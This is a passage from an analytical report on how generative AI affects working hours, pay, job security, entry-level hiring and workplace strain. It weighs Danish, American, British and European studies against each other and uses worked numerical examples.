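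A shorter working week would turn the time saved into free time more reliably, since the employer reduces the hours directly. Mullens and Laurijssen (2024), in *An organizational working time reduction*, followed the employees of an organisation that did this and measured their well-being and work-family conflict. The reduction was unrelated to AI. To test whether AI can make up for the lost hours, an employer could give a shorter week to some teams that have an AI tool and some that do not. If only the teams with the tool kept up their output, the tool would explain the difference.

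The average time savings are too small for a four-day week. Moving from five eight-hour days to four would require saving 480 minutes a week, and American users reported saving 130, enough to leave about two hours early on Friday. The software developers might be able to work a four-day week, but only if their employer wanted the same output as before.

### Leisure, output or fewer staff

Suppose a team of 20 people works 800 hours a week, and AI cuts the time needed for the team's work by 5%, to 760 hours. Each person could work two hours less a week, the team could produce about 5% more, or the employer could have 19 people do the same work.

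Workers are most likely to keep the time AI saves when their output is fixed and their employer either cannot see the saving or has agreed to share it. Suh and Oh's model predicts the same for salaried staff with fixed quotas. Staff paid by the hour have less reason to finish early, because they would lose pay.

Workers tend to use saved time to produce more when there is always more to do, as in software, or when managers raise the target. In a hospital with a waiting list, this may be the best use of the time. The most likely result is fewer staff when customers want no more of the product and the employer can pool the saved time. Pooling is fairly easy in a call centre, where any agent can take the next call. It is harder in an office where 20 specialists each save a few minutes, though the employer may still decide not to replace the next specialist who leaves.

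A firm that reduces working time on its own is at a disadvantage against competitors that don't. Tabarrok, who has argued that society can choose how to share out a reduction in work, suggested to Lichtenberg that governments declare an "AI dividend" in the form of extra public holidays. Since the holidays would apply to every firm in the country, no domestic rival could gain by refusing them. They would be less helpful to people who work on holidays, such as waiters and nurses.

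Existing surveys are too small to show which outcome is most common. One day's diary may not reflect a person's usual week, because someone interviewed about a Sunday may report no work at all. In Jiang and colleagues' data, the standard deviation of weekly hours is 30.4. Even with all 22,400 or so diaries that the American survey collects in two years, split evenly between exposed and other workers before and after AI, the margin of error would be about 1.6 hours either way. That is slightly more than the 91 minutes that Korean users reported saving.

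Researchers would get a more precise answer by following the same people over time, especially if the employer introduced the tool in randomly chosen teams first. They would need to record each person's AI use, output target, pay and the time of day they worked. Time of day matters because a worker who leaves an hour early but spends an hour prompting an AI agent after dinner works the same total hours as before.

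## What AI does to pay and job security

Two years after ChatGPT's launch, Danish records showed no effect of chatbots on their users' earnings. Hiring has changed more visibly than pay. In the United States, employment has fallen among people in their early twenties in occupations exposed to AI, mainly because firms are hiring fewer of them. Economists disagree about how much of the decline AI has caused.

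### How AI can raise or lower pay

A worker who produces more is worth more to an employer, but pay tends to rise only if other employers would also bid for the extra output. If every translator has the same chatbot, one who works 20% faster with it has no advantage to bargain with. Workers do better when AI raises the value of a skill they already have. In *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work* (Singh, 2026), an economist at King's College London gives the example of checking software code. AI produces far more code than people used to write, and only an experienced engineer can find the weaknesses in it.

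AI lowers pay when it gives the employer an alternative to the worker. Someone earning £35,000 is in a weak position to ask for more if software could do most of the job for £10,000, even if the employer would rather keep a person.

AI can also lower pay by taking over a job's expert tasks, so that more people qualify for the job. Klein Teeselink and Dan Carey looked for this effect in salaries. Klein Teeselink told Singh that they found early evidence that, among jobs with the same number of exposed tasks, salaries rise where the exposed tasks are the easy ones, relative to jobs where they are the hard ones. An index that only counts exposed tasks would treat both kinds of job alike.

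Finally, an employer can use AI to set pay worker by worker. For example, a delivery company might need three couriers whose minimum rates for a trip are £4, £5 and £6. If it pays everyone the same rate, it has to pay £6 each, or £18 in total. If software can estimate each courier's minimum from the offers they have accepted and refused, the company can pay £15. The courier who would work for £4 loses most and probably has the fewest alternatives. But individual rates can also create work when the company does not need all three couriers. If each trip is worth £7 to the company, it would hire only two couriers at a single rate, because hiring the third would raise the bill by £8, from £10 to £18. With individual rates, the third courier costs £6 and gets the work.

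Under the ILO's framework, paying three people different amounts for the same trip affects equal treatment as well as earnings. Most studies of AI and pay would not reveal such differences because they compare averages across occupations or firms.

### Earnings in Denmark

Denmark's tax authorities record each employee's earnings and hours every month. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked these records to a late 2024 survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. The workers came from 11 occupations in which chatbots seemed likely to have early effects, including software developers, office clerks, journalists, accountants and teachers. The survey asked whether people used chatbots and whether their employer encouraged it. Humlum and Vestergaard could therefore compare users with non-users in the same occupation rather than infer use from an exposure score.

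When Humlum and Vestergaard compared changes over time, they found no effect of chatbots on earnings, hours or hourly wages. They could rule out an average effect larger than 2% by December 2024, when their records end. They also found no effect for people who used chatbots every day or who reported saving more than an hour a day. None of the 11 occupations showed a significant effect, although those estimates are less precise. When asked, 97.7% of users said chatbots had made no difference to their earnings. Compared with non-users whose employers did not encourage chatbots, users earned about 9% more if their employer encouraged use and 4% more if it did not, but these gaps already existed before ChatGPT.

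The Danish study can rule out effects on earnings larger than 2%, but the gains that employers could have shared were also small. In the first version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) estimated that AI saved users an average of 3% of their time. If employers had turned all of that into pay, earnings would have risen by 3%, and the study would have detected the increase. If they had passed on a third, the study could have missed the 1% increase. The result therefore shows that users did not receive most of the gain as pay, but they may have received a little.

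The comparison of users and non-users covers only people who still worked in one of the 11 occupations in June 2024, so it leaves out anyone who had lost such a job and not found another. To address this, Humlum and Vestergaard also followed everyone the workplaces had employed before ChatGPT, including those who later left. Hours changed no differently for people whose original workplace encouraged chatbots than for people whose workplace did not.

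Chatbot users were, however, more likely than non-users to have changed occupation, especially into IT support and office work. Earnings of the users who changed grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that chatbots give newcomers access to expertise they would otherwise lack, but acknowledge that people who have just changed occupation may simply find chatbots more useful. The faster earnings growth is hard to attribute to AI in any case, because people often change occupation for better pay, and most of the other Danes had not changed. A comparison with people who switched without using a chatbot would be more informative.

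### Newer evidence on pay

American studies disagree on whether pay rises or falls in work exposed to AI. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) found that earnings rose in more exposed occupations, with little or no effect on unemployment. IESE Insight, published by the Spanish business school IESE, found that pay fell in American knowledge-intensive services such as finance and information. It reports that wages in highly exposed sectors fell by 4.9% in official statistics, while advertised pay fell by 8.7% and starting pay by 10.8%. People in junior positions fared worst, whatever their age.

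Advertised and starting pay might well fall first, since employers rarely cut the salaries of existing employees, but the best payroll data do not show the same drop. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used monthly records up to June 2026 from the payroll company ADP, covering between 3.5 and 5 million American employees. They found no obvious relationship between AI exposure and real starting pay among young people starting a new job. Among employees who stayed with the same firm, base pay grew slightly more slowly in more exposed occupations, at all ages.

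Payroll records deserve more weight than advertised pay because they show what firms actually paid, but they also have gaps. Brynjolfsson and colleagues observe base salaries but not bonuses, overtime, commissions, shares or tips, which make up the largest part of pay in the occupations most exposed to AI. A bank could halve its junior analysts' bonuses and these figures would not change. The finding that earnings rose in exposed occupations has a different weakness, because average earnings also rise when firms stop hiring juniors.

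In Britain, Klein Teeselink found that salaries fell in firms and occupations exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones, with the effects concentrated in well-paid work. According to a summary of Klein Teeselink (2025) in *Generative AI and Labor Market Outcomes*, AI may therefore narrow wage inequality. The ILO's low pay rate would not reflect such a decline, because well-paid staff would still earn far more than its cut-off.

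### Earnings on freelance platforms

Freelancers have no salary, so their income falls as soon as demand for their work does. *AI and Jobs* (2023) examined a large online platform before and after ChatGPT's launch. Translators got fewer jobs and earned less from them, while web developers did better. The paper's explanation is that improvements in AI help workers until AI can do most of their job well, and harm them after that. On this account, translation had passed that point by the end of 2022, but web development had not.

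If the explanation is right, the good news for web developers may be out of date. Klein Teeselink told Singh in May 2026 that he no longer writes code himself and only checks what AI has written, so he may no longer need a research assistant for coding.

Freelance income also depends on how customers respond to lower prices. Klein Teeselink imagines a freelance researcher who sells ten studies a year at $10,000 each and earns $100,000. AI halves the time a study takes, and competition then halves the price. If customers order 15 studies at the new price, the researcher earns $75,000. If they order 25, the researcher earns $125,000 or shares the extra work with newcomers. Economists know little about which occupations would see sales grow enough to more than offset the lower price. Klein Teeselink expects translators to sell much more work in some form, for example by checking whether an AI-translated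 advertisement would offend Hungarian readers.

### Different kinds of insecurity

AI can make work less secure in several ways, and the evidence on each is different.

Workers displaced by new technology had lower earnings and less job security for the next ten years than workers who never lost a job that way, according to Goldman Sachs research summarised by the education consultancy Whiteboard Advisors. So far, there is little sign that AI has caused large-scale dismissals. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the rate at which American workers leave or lose their jobs has fallen since 2022, and that for young workers it fell at least as much where exposure to AI is highest as where it is lowest. However, they cite a study of California unemployment claims that found tentative evidence of more layoffs among graduates exposed to AI.

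The ILO's indicators of stability and security do not measure the harm to people whom no firm hires, because those people have not lost a job. That harm appears under employment opportunities, for instance in the share of young people who are neither working nor studying. Fewer vacancies also make it harder for people with jobs to leave a bad employer. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) quotes the economist Gene Sperling, who argues for full employment because "tighter job markets give workers options" and let them demand better pay and conditions.

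Moves to less stable contracts are the hardest to trace. The main ADP sample covers only full-time employees. Brynjolfsson and colleagues got similar results when they included part-time and temporary staff, but freelancers are not on the payroll. If a firm ends a designer's contract and then buys the same work from her as a freelancer, she counts as having left, and there has been no surge in departures. A firm that gives new work to freelancers instead of hiring more designers would look the same in the data as a firm with less work.

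Fear of these events is itself a loss, and so far more people have felt it than have experienced the events. In late 2025, about one in ten American household heads worried about losing their job to AI.

### Young workers in the United States

Brynjolfsson and colleagues sorted occupations into five groups by their exposure to AI and tracked employment in each age group from November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to June 2026. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. The most exposed occupations therefore had 19% fewer young workers than if they had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). The shortfall was 15% a year earlier.

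Older workers show no comparable gap. At ages 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed groups of occupations grew by about 10%. Employment rose by 6% across the whole sample and by 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so the payroll data do not support claims that AI has already destroyed jobs across the economy. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so a large change in their employment hardly affects the total.

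AI's effect on employment seems to depend on how people use it. Anthropic publishes data on whether people ask its AI model Claude to do a task for them or to help them do it. Where people mostly hand tasks over, employment of young workers has fallen. A one-standard-deviation increase in the measure of handing tasks over is associated with about 10% lower employment at ages 22 to 25, and this association weakens steadily with age. Where people mostly use Claude for help, employment of young workers has not fallen in the same way, and workers aged 41 and over have done slightly better.

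Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI can replace knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer. It is less able to replace the knowledge people gain through practice.

### Interest rates, remote work and timing

Critics of the study have argued that higher borrowing costs could explain the weak hiring, because the Federal Reserve started to raise interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. Others point to remote work, which may make firms reluctant to hire beginners, or to the disruption of schooling during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations by comparing occupations that were similar in each respect. The table shows the gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations for workers aged 22 to 25, with margins of error calculated from the published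 standard errors.

| Occupations made comparable on | Gap, percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −25.0 to −10.8 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −25.8 to −9.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −24.2 to −6.2 |
| Share of graduates | −9.1 | −19.5 to +1.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19.2 to +3.2 |

Interest rates make almost no difference, partly because the occupations most sensitive to them, such as construction, have little exposure to AI. But the measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may understate how the 2022 rate increases affected office jobs.

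Remote work is harder to dismiss as an explanation, because few jobs that people can do from home have low exposure to AI, so the two effects are difficult to separate. British Progress' *How the WFH factor complicates the AI jobs story* discusses this problem. Another team, using online career profiles and job advertisements, found that remote work accounted for much of the apparent effect of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated that analysis on payroll data and still found a link with AI.

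Controlling for education halves the gap, and nobody can say with confidence how to interpret this. If AI replaces the knowledge that universities teach, controlling for education removes part of AI's effect, and the larger figure is the right one. If graduates' prospects worsened for other reasons, such as poorer schooling during the pandemic, the smaller figure is better, and it could be zero.

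The timing raises a further doubt, since few firms can have reorganised their work around ChatGPT within weeks of its launch. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (February 2026) compared young workers within the same firm in the same month, which removes anything that affects the whole firm equally, and found that the decline became significant only in 2024. They accept that other causes probably account for at least part of the earlier fall. A start in 2024 fits the spread of AI better, but it also means AI is responsible for less of the total decline.

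The trends had also diverged before. Exposed occupations gained about 13 percentage points relative to the others in the first months of the pandemic and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss reversed the earlier gain, returning these occupations to their 2018 and 2019 position by November 2022. Recovery from the pandemic can't easily explain the other 17 points, or why the gap kept widening after interest rates started to fall.

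The most serious difficulty is that national data show a much smaller gap. Between 2022 and 2024, the young workers' gap was 13.2 points in the ADP records but 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The smaller figure could be due to chance. The two sources show similar gaps in professional, information and financial services, at 23.1 and 21.3 points, but different ones in education, health and public administration. The decline therefore looks real in the kind of offices where AI is most useful, but 19% is too high for the whole American economy.

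### British firms and the view of executives

Klein Teeselink's British study has a similar design. He scored each firm by the average exposure of its employees' occupations, and compared more and less exposed firms before and after ChatGPT. According to British Progress, he used 75 million records of individual periods of employment and found that the most exposed firms had cut total employment by 4.5% within 18 months. The effects were largest in junior positions, well-paid occupations and London. He found no difference in low-wage industries.

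Firms may have cut back without automating anything. Klein Teeselink told Singh that his results could reflect uncertainty, because an employer that doesn't know whether it will need analysts in three years may prefer not to hire any now. This would still be bad for applicants, but it could reverse once employers knew what AI can do.

For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The survey ran from November 2025 to January 2026, and 69% of the firms used AI, according to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*. *Firm Data on AI* reports that nine in ten executives said AI had had no impact on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. Over the next three years, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%, while employees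 expected it to raise employment by 0.5%.

A cut of 0.7% is seven jobs in a firm of a thousand people. If beginners were a tenth of the staff and the firm made the whole cut by hiring fewer of them, the number of beginners would fall by 7%. AI can therefore have a small effect on firms and a large effect on young people. Executives may also leave out vacancies they never opened when they count the effects of AI.

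### Missing white-collar jobs

The Burning Glass Institute, an American labour market research group, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* with the non-profit RAISE US in November 2026. According to Irwin and Brown, the report estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than expected from its growth between 2005 and 2019. The country has lost about 700,000 of these jobs since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the 1.5 million gap to firms hiring fewer people rather than to layoffs.

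The estimate depends heavily on the assumed trend. There are about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, compared with 33.4 million if the earlier trend had continued. If an ageing population or another factor unrelated to AI would have slowed growth by half a percentage point a year since 2019, the expected number would be about 32.3 million and the gap would shrink to under half a million. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. RAISE US also has an interest in the subject. It is starting with more than $500 million for programmes such as retraining, and its partners include Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, according to Boak (2026), in *AI is plowing through the workplace*.

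In the year to June 2026, the share of job advertisements that were for entry-level posts was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021 in industries that use AI widely, but it hardly changed in the economy as a whole. For example, if the average share was 20%, it would have fallen to between 18.4% and 19.4%. This decline is modest and in the same direction as the change in the payroll data.

### Why the results differ

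| Study | Place and end of data | Comparison | Pay | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Denmark, December 2024 | Chatbot users and workplaces that encourage use, against others | No effect above 2% | No effect, including on early-career jobs |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | United States, June 2026 | Exposed against less exposed occupations | Little change in base pay | 19% shortfall at ages 22 to 25, none for experienced workers |
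| Klein Teeselink | Britain, 2025 | Exposed against less exposed firms and occupations | Lower | Fewer, mainly junior |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Four countries, January 2026 | Executives' own estimates | Not reported | No effect at nine in ten firms |

Age explains much of the difference in findings between studies. The studies that find little effect on jobs mostly look at workers of all ages together or at whole firms, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find little effect when they do this.

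It doesn't explain the Danish result, because Humlum and Vestergaard looked at early-career workers separately. Early-career employment fell in several exposed Danish occupations, as in the United States, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others. The estimates rule out a drop of more than a third of a percentage point in early-career workers' share of jobs at those workplaces. About 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbots, so adoption could account for at most 0.14 percentage points of the 0.6-point total decline, or just under a quarter.

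The two countries thus show a similar pattern, but researchers disagree about its cause. Studies based on exposure detect any change in hiring for jobs that AI might do, whatever the reason. Humlum and Vestergaard detect only the changes firms make after adopting AI. If employers everywhere hired fewer juniors because they expected AI to replace them, the American and British method would find a large effect and the Danish method would find none. Klein Teeselink's point about uncertainty is consistent with this explanation, but a cause unrelated to AI would also fit the results.

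One American study is an exception. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* followed 62 million workers at more than 280,000 firms and found that junior employment fell sharply after a firm adopted AI. According to British Progress, a version with 65 million workers found a 9% fall within six quarters. The study counts a firm as an adopter when it advertises for people to build AI into its operations, which suggests a bigger commitment than letting staff use a chatbot. Such firms may also have been changing in other ways. Humlum and Vestergaard question how well job advertisements capture the actual use of AI tools. They found no effect even at workplaces that added their own chatbot and training.

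The Danish study's main limitation today is that its records end before AI agents became common at work, so it cannot rule out effects on pay in 2026. The ADP data run later, but that does not fully explain the different findings on jobs, since the ADP gap was already about 13 points in 2024. National differences seem less important. Hiring and firing cost about as little in Denmark as in the United States, and Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on pay whether unions negotiate it centrally, as for teachers, or workers bargain individually. AI has probably had little average effect on the pay of people who kept their jobs, at least until the end of 2024. It has likely reduced openings for young office workers, though by less than the headline figure and perhaps more through employers' expectations than through automation.

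### Entry-level jobs and the chance to learn

Fewer openings for beginners also mean fewer opportunities for growth, one of the six aspects of job decency that Ghosh and colleagues asked about. Klein Teeselink describes junior work as an exchange in which young people do tedious tasks for modest pay and gain expertise. Working well with AI usually requires that expertise, so a firm that gives the tedious tasks to AI may later lack people who can judge the AI's output.

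AI could undermine this exchange. Suppose a trainee earns £30,000 a year and does routine work that would otherwise cost the firm £28,000, so training this person costs a net £2,000 a year. If AI can do the same work for £3,000, the trainee now costs £27,000 more than the software, despite working just as hard and learning just as much as before. The firm may still need experienced staff in five years, but it can hope to recruit them from competitors, and if every firm reasons this way, none of them will train new staff.

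Some employers seem to have kept entry-level jobs but raised the requirements. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Entry-level work didn't disappear, PwC finds with 'seniorization'*, reports that research by the consultancy PwC found these jobs now demand more than young applicants can offer. Those who are hired might learn faster than earlier recruits because the dull part of the job has gone, but it is hard to get the experience needed to qualify.

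AI may make other routes easier. The Burning Glass report describes new paths between jobs "for those who can reach them", and the Danish chatbot users who moved into IT support may be an example. Klein Teeselink also thinks AI could be an excellent private tutor for people who could never afford one. But a tutor mainly passes on the kind of knowledge that AI already has. Learning to deal with a difficult client, or to notice that accounts look wrong, usually takes practice on real cases.

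Surveys of workers cannot easily detect this loss. The ILO's indicator for recent job training and the questionnaires on prospects for advancement both cover only people who have work. All eight IT workers in Ghosh and colleagues' study expected plenty of opportunities to learn, but the study could not have included graduates who had failed to get a first job in IT. To measure the effect on growth, researchers would need to follow whole cohorts of school and university leavers, including those who never enter the occupation they trained for.

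## Whether AI makes work safer or more strained

In a 2024 Eurofound survey, employees in Europe whose performance is monitored by software reported heavier demands and more strain than other employees, while people who use generative AI reported less monotonous work. Neither finding proves that the software was the cause. There is less evidence on physical safety. AI can take people out of dangerous places, but in the United States the occupations with the worst physical conditions are mostly ones current AI hardly affects.

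The ILO's safety statistics leave out stress, so studies of strain rely instead on the concept of psychosocial risks, which are features of work organisation, such as overload or constant monitoring, that can harm mental or physical health. Karimova (2026) explains in the ILO working paper *AI Systems at Work* that these risks can lead to depression, heart disease and disorders of the muscles and joints. Workers also know less about them than about health and safety risks in general. In Eurofound's *European Working Conditions Survey 2024*, 14% of EU workers felt poorly informed about health and safety risks, while 29% were unaware of any measures to prevent work-related stress.

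### Where AI can make work safer

The ILO set out the benefits and dangers in *Revolutionizing health and safety* (2025), a report for its World Day for Safety and Health at Work. ILO staff reviewed policies and documents and interviewed people with relevant knowledge, according to Safety+Health's *New tech must be carefully managed to keep workers safe*. The report covers robots, "smart" safety equipment, virtual reality, algorithmic management, and working arrangements such as telework and platform work. Its main conclusion, according to AIHA's *ILO Report Highlights Risks and Benefits of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is that automation and smart monitoring can reduce exposure to hazards and prevent injuries but also introduce new risks. A review of this kind can identify possible effects but can't show how many injuries AI has prevented.

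Robots offer the most direct protection. A drone can inspect a damaged roof so that nobody has to climb it, and a robotic arm can do the lifting that wears out a person's back. Collaborative robots, or cobots, bring back some of the danger because they work beside people. Karimova notes that cobots can injure workers, or overload them by moving at a pace that doesn't suit them. Only 3% of EU workers used a cobot in 2024, according to Eurofound's press release *New technologies reshaping work, not destroying jobs*.

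AI can also detect hazards, for instance by analysing camera images or readings from sensors that workers wear. But because serious hazards are rare, most of the alarms can be false even when the system makes few errors. Suppose people in a warehouse walk near forklift trucks 10,000 times a month, and 10 of those encounters are dangerous. A system that catches nine of the ten, and wrongly raises the alarm in 1% of the harmless cases, will produce about 109 alarms, of which 100 are false. The nine real warnings could save a life, but people who hear eleven false alarms for every real one may start to ignore them.

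Employers can also use safety equipment for other purposes. A lorry tracker that shows when the driver needs a rest also shows how long the driver stopped for lunch. Comcare, Australia's national workplace health and safety authority, considers satellite tracking of company vehicles intrusive when employers use it to judge performance, but not when they use it for safety.

### How AI can add strain

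Software can add strain by setting the pace of work. If a program assigns each task as soon as the last one ends, workers lose the short pauses in their day unless someone has designed the program to include them. A supervisor who assigns work in person may at least notice that someone is struggling.

Software can also monitor workers continuously. Microsoft Teams, for example, can record when someone is active, how many messages they post, which calls they join and how long they share their screen. These figures are easy to collect and easy to mistake for productivity. A programmer who thinks about a fault for an hour and then changes one line looks idle if judged by keystrokes. Staff who know this may type more or skip a break to keep their figures up.

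AI may also take over the easy work and leave people with the hard cases. Suppose a helpdesk worker's seven-hour shift consists of 45 simple calls of four minutes each and 20 difficult ones of 12 minutes each. If a chatbot takes all the simple calls and the shift stays full, the worker handles 35 difficult calls a day instead of 20, for the same hours and pay. According to the European Training Foundation's research review *The Impact of AI on Labour Markets* (2026), AI often makes work more intense in this way, because people's effort shifts to tasks that demand more thought and emotion. The review also reports that some applications reduce workload, and that other workers end up with too little to think about.

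### From surveillance to psychosocial risk

Karimova, a lawyer at the ILO, traces how such practices become health risks, starting from the ILO's list of nine aspects of work that can cause stress. These include workload, control over the job, relations with colleagues and the boundary between work and home. AI can affect all nine. For example, it can replace conversations with messages from a system or leave people unsure what their role is.

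Karimova thinks researchers may need new categories for some of the risks, because they fit the old list poorly. These are intrusive surveillance, loss of autonomy in digital workplaces, and the collection of large amounts of data by systems that workers cannot see into.

The risks can reinforce one another. An employer that uses AI to assess staff needs data about them, so monitoring expands. The system may score someone wrongly because it lacks context, such as the fact that a customer needed extra time. Staff who can't find out what the system recorded or how it calculated a score can't correct the mistake. Their safest response is presumably to keep every score high and do whatever the system suggests, even where they are formally allowed to use their own judgment.

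The link between autonomy and health is the best supported part of this account. The World Health Organization's guidelines associate low control over one's work with symptoms of mental ill health, and higher control with less emotional exhaustion. That research concerns jobs in general, but some studies of automation have similar findings. Kaber and Endsley found in 2004 that people supervising a control task performed best with low to intermediate automation. Higher levels added to their mental workload and weakened their feeling of control. In a German survey of 8,000 employees, working conditions tended to be worse where technology made more of the decisions. But people seem to need control mainly over expert work, and may lose nothing when a machine completely takes over a simple, repetitive task.

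### How strong that evidence is

Karimova reviewed law and existing research, did no new fieldwork, and deliberately left out AI's safety benefits. The paper can therefore show that a risk exists, but not whether AI does more harm than good.

Karimova's evidence on the spread of algorithmic management comes partly from a survey by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. It covered 6,047 mid-level managers in six countries, and 74% said their firm used at least one software tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate employees. In the United States, 90% did. The share of workers managed by software must be lower, because a firm counts as a user even if the tool covers only one department. Of the managers surveyed, 27% were concerned that workers' physical and mental health was not adequately protected.

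Hertel-Fernandez (2024) surveyed 1,273 American workers. Among those who said their employer monitored their productivity electronically "all the time", 46% agreed that they worked too fast, compared with 15% of those whose employer never did so. This comparison is not enough to support Karimova's conclusion that AI "is responsible for" problems with workload, trust and motivation, because not all electronic monitoring involves AI, and employers may monitor most closely in jobs that were already rushed.

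An invented example shows how much difference that could make. Suppose 60% of warehouse workers and 10% of office workers feel rushed, whether or not anyone monitors them. If warehouse workers make up 72% of the constantly monitored group and 10% of the unmonitored group, and office workers make up the rest, then 46% of the monitored group and 15% of the unmonitored group will feel rushed. These match the survey's figures, even though monitoring has no effect in the example. Differences between jobs probably don't explain all of the real gap, but a survey taken once can't show how much they explain.

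PEROSH (2025), a review of 39 papers and reports from 2022 to 2024, reached a conclusion close to Karimova's. It found that managing people by algorithm adds to workload and time pressure and reduces workers' control and their contact with colleagues. The review links this combination to stress, burnout, anxiety and accidents. Agreement among many studies makes a chance result less likely, but the studies may all share the same weakness if they compare monitored jobs with unmonitored jobs of a different kind.

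### Who uses generative AI in Europe

Eurofound's 2024 survey is broader because it covers all kinds of jobs. Interviewers spoke face to face with 36,644 randomly chosen workers in 35 countries, for about 45 minutes each. They asked whether people's jobs involved using AI that "simplifies complex mental tasks or makes recommendations", and gave ChatGPT and similar tools as examples. Twelve per cent said yes.

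Henseke (2026) found in *From Exposure to Adoption* that the share of workers who used AI ranged from under 3% in Bosnia and Herzegovina to about a quarter in Luxembourg. It was 1.5% in the fifth of jobs least exposed to generative AI and nearly 25% in the most exposed fifth. Men were more likely to use AI than women (13.8% against 9.7%). The gap was widest in the most exposed occupations, where men were 7.5 percentage points more likely to use AI than women in the same occupation.

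Most of the interviews took place in the first half of 2024, so these shares are now much too low. The European Commission's survey of EU workers, which continued into 2025 and used a broader definition, found that 30% used AI tools.

Eurofound reports that users of generative AI had fewer monotonous tasks and were more likely to assess the quality of their own work, particularly if they were professionals or managers. Optimists would expect the first result. The greater self-assessment could mean that workers have more responsibility, or simply that they have to check what the AI has written.

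However, the users may have had less monotonous jobs even before they started using AI. Henseke found that within exposed occupations, workers with degrees, more abstract tasks and more say in how their workplace was run were the most likely to use AI.

Henseke also tested whether AI had changed people's tasks. Compared with similar workers who did not use AI, users were 13 percentage points more likely to say that technology had removed some of their tasks and 10 points more likely to say that it had created new ones. To separate the effect of AI from differences between users and non-users, Henseke then compared broad occupational groups across countries, using the fact that exposed occupations take up AI faster where national adoption is high. Henseke found no clearly detectable effect on tasks in this comparison. However, the survey asked about technology in general and did not record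 how often people used AI, so the analysis could have missed a modest effect.

### Who is managed by software

Far more people were managed by software. According to Eurofound's *A new world of work*, 26% of workers in the EU said that a computer program decided some elements of their work. This was most common in financial services, where programs allocated tasks or monitored performance for about a third of workers. Automated scheduling was most common in transport.

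Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026) examines how algorithmic management relates to strain among employees. Eurofound defines job strain as a situation in which a job's demands exceed its resources, such as autonomy and support.

| What the program does | Share of EU employees | Link with job strain | Whether it adds to the harm from strain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors performance | 19% | Strong | Yes, slightly |
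| Allocates tasks | 18% | Weakest of the three | No |
| Sets working hours | 10% | Strong | No, and may ease it a little |

Employees under any of these practices reported higher demands of almost every kind, with the largest differences in workload, time pressure and emotional demands. They also reported more physical risks and job insecurity.

The last column of the table concerns people whose jobs are already strained. Eurofound found that monitored employees in these jobs were more exhausted, had more conflict between work and family, and were less engaged than the separate effects of strain and monitoring would predict if added together. For automated scheduling, adding the separate effects slightly overestimated the combined effect, possibly because a fixed rota tells overstretched workers when their shift will end.

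The European Commission's survey distinguishes more finely between practices. Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026) used it and found that algorithmic management is associated with less autonomy, less ability to take breaks and more stress. The associations with lost discretion and more intense work were strongest where software directed how people did a task or how fast they worked. Outcomes tended to be worse where several practices were used together, and results varied considerably between countries.

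Estimates of how many people work under such systems depend on the question asked. Social Europe's *The Algorithmic Workplace*, which draws on the Commission's survey, reports that digital devices automatically allocate working time for 24% of EU workers, more than twice the 10% in Eurofound's survey. Eurofound counted only people who said that a program determined, to a large or some extent, when they had to work. In the Commission's survey, 37% said employers used digital tools to monitor working hours, but a system that records when people arrive and leave need not affect how they do their jobs. Control is tighter on online platforms. In a separate survey of people who work through them, Eurofound found that 43% fell into its most intensive category, which combines close surveillance, game-like rewards, little choice of tasks and penalties for poor performance.

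Eurofound's comparison has the same weakness as the American one. Banks and transport firms sometimes monitor staff because regulations require it, and trading or driving would be stressful even without the software. It is therefore unclear how much strain would remain if an employer stopped monitoring.

AI's effects on safety and strain are hard to detect in national trends. The share of EU workers who say that work harms their health fell from 26.7% in 2010 to 25.5% in 2024. But if monitoring had raised that share by five percentage points among the 19% of employees it covers, the overall figure would have risen by only about one point, and other improvements could easily have hidden that rise. Workers' influence over how work is organised has declined over the past 15 years, but AI can hardly be the main reason, since few people used it for most of that period.

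### The same workers over time

Studies that follow individuals over several years avoid some of these problems, because they compare each person's health with their own earlier health. Giuntella and colleagues took this approach with German workers in the years before ChatGPT, in the study that found slightly shorter hours among those exposed to AI. They found no evidence that exposure to AI had harmed mental health or well-being on average. Workers' ratings of their own health improved slightly, mainly among people without a degree, and the physical intensity of exposed jobs declined.

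Giuntella and colleagues provide the best evidence that AI can relieve physical strain. However, when they used workers' own reports of their exposure to AI instead of a measure based on occupation, they found small declines in life and job satisfaction. An average across exposed occupations can also conceal opposite effects. For example, AI might reduce strain for a technician whose software finds faults but increase it for a packer whose software counts parcels.

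### Whether AI reaches the worst jobs

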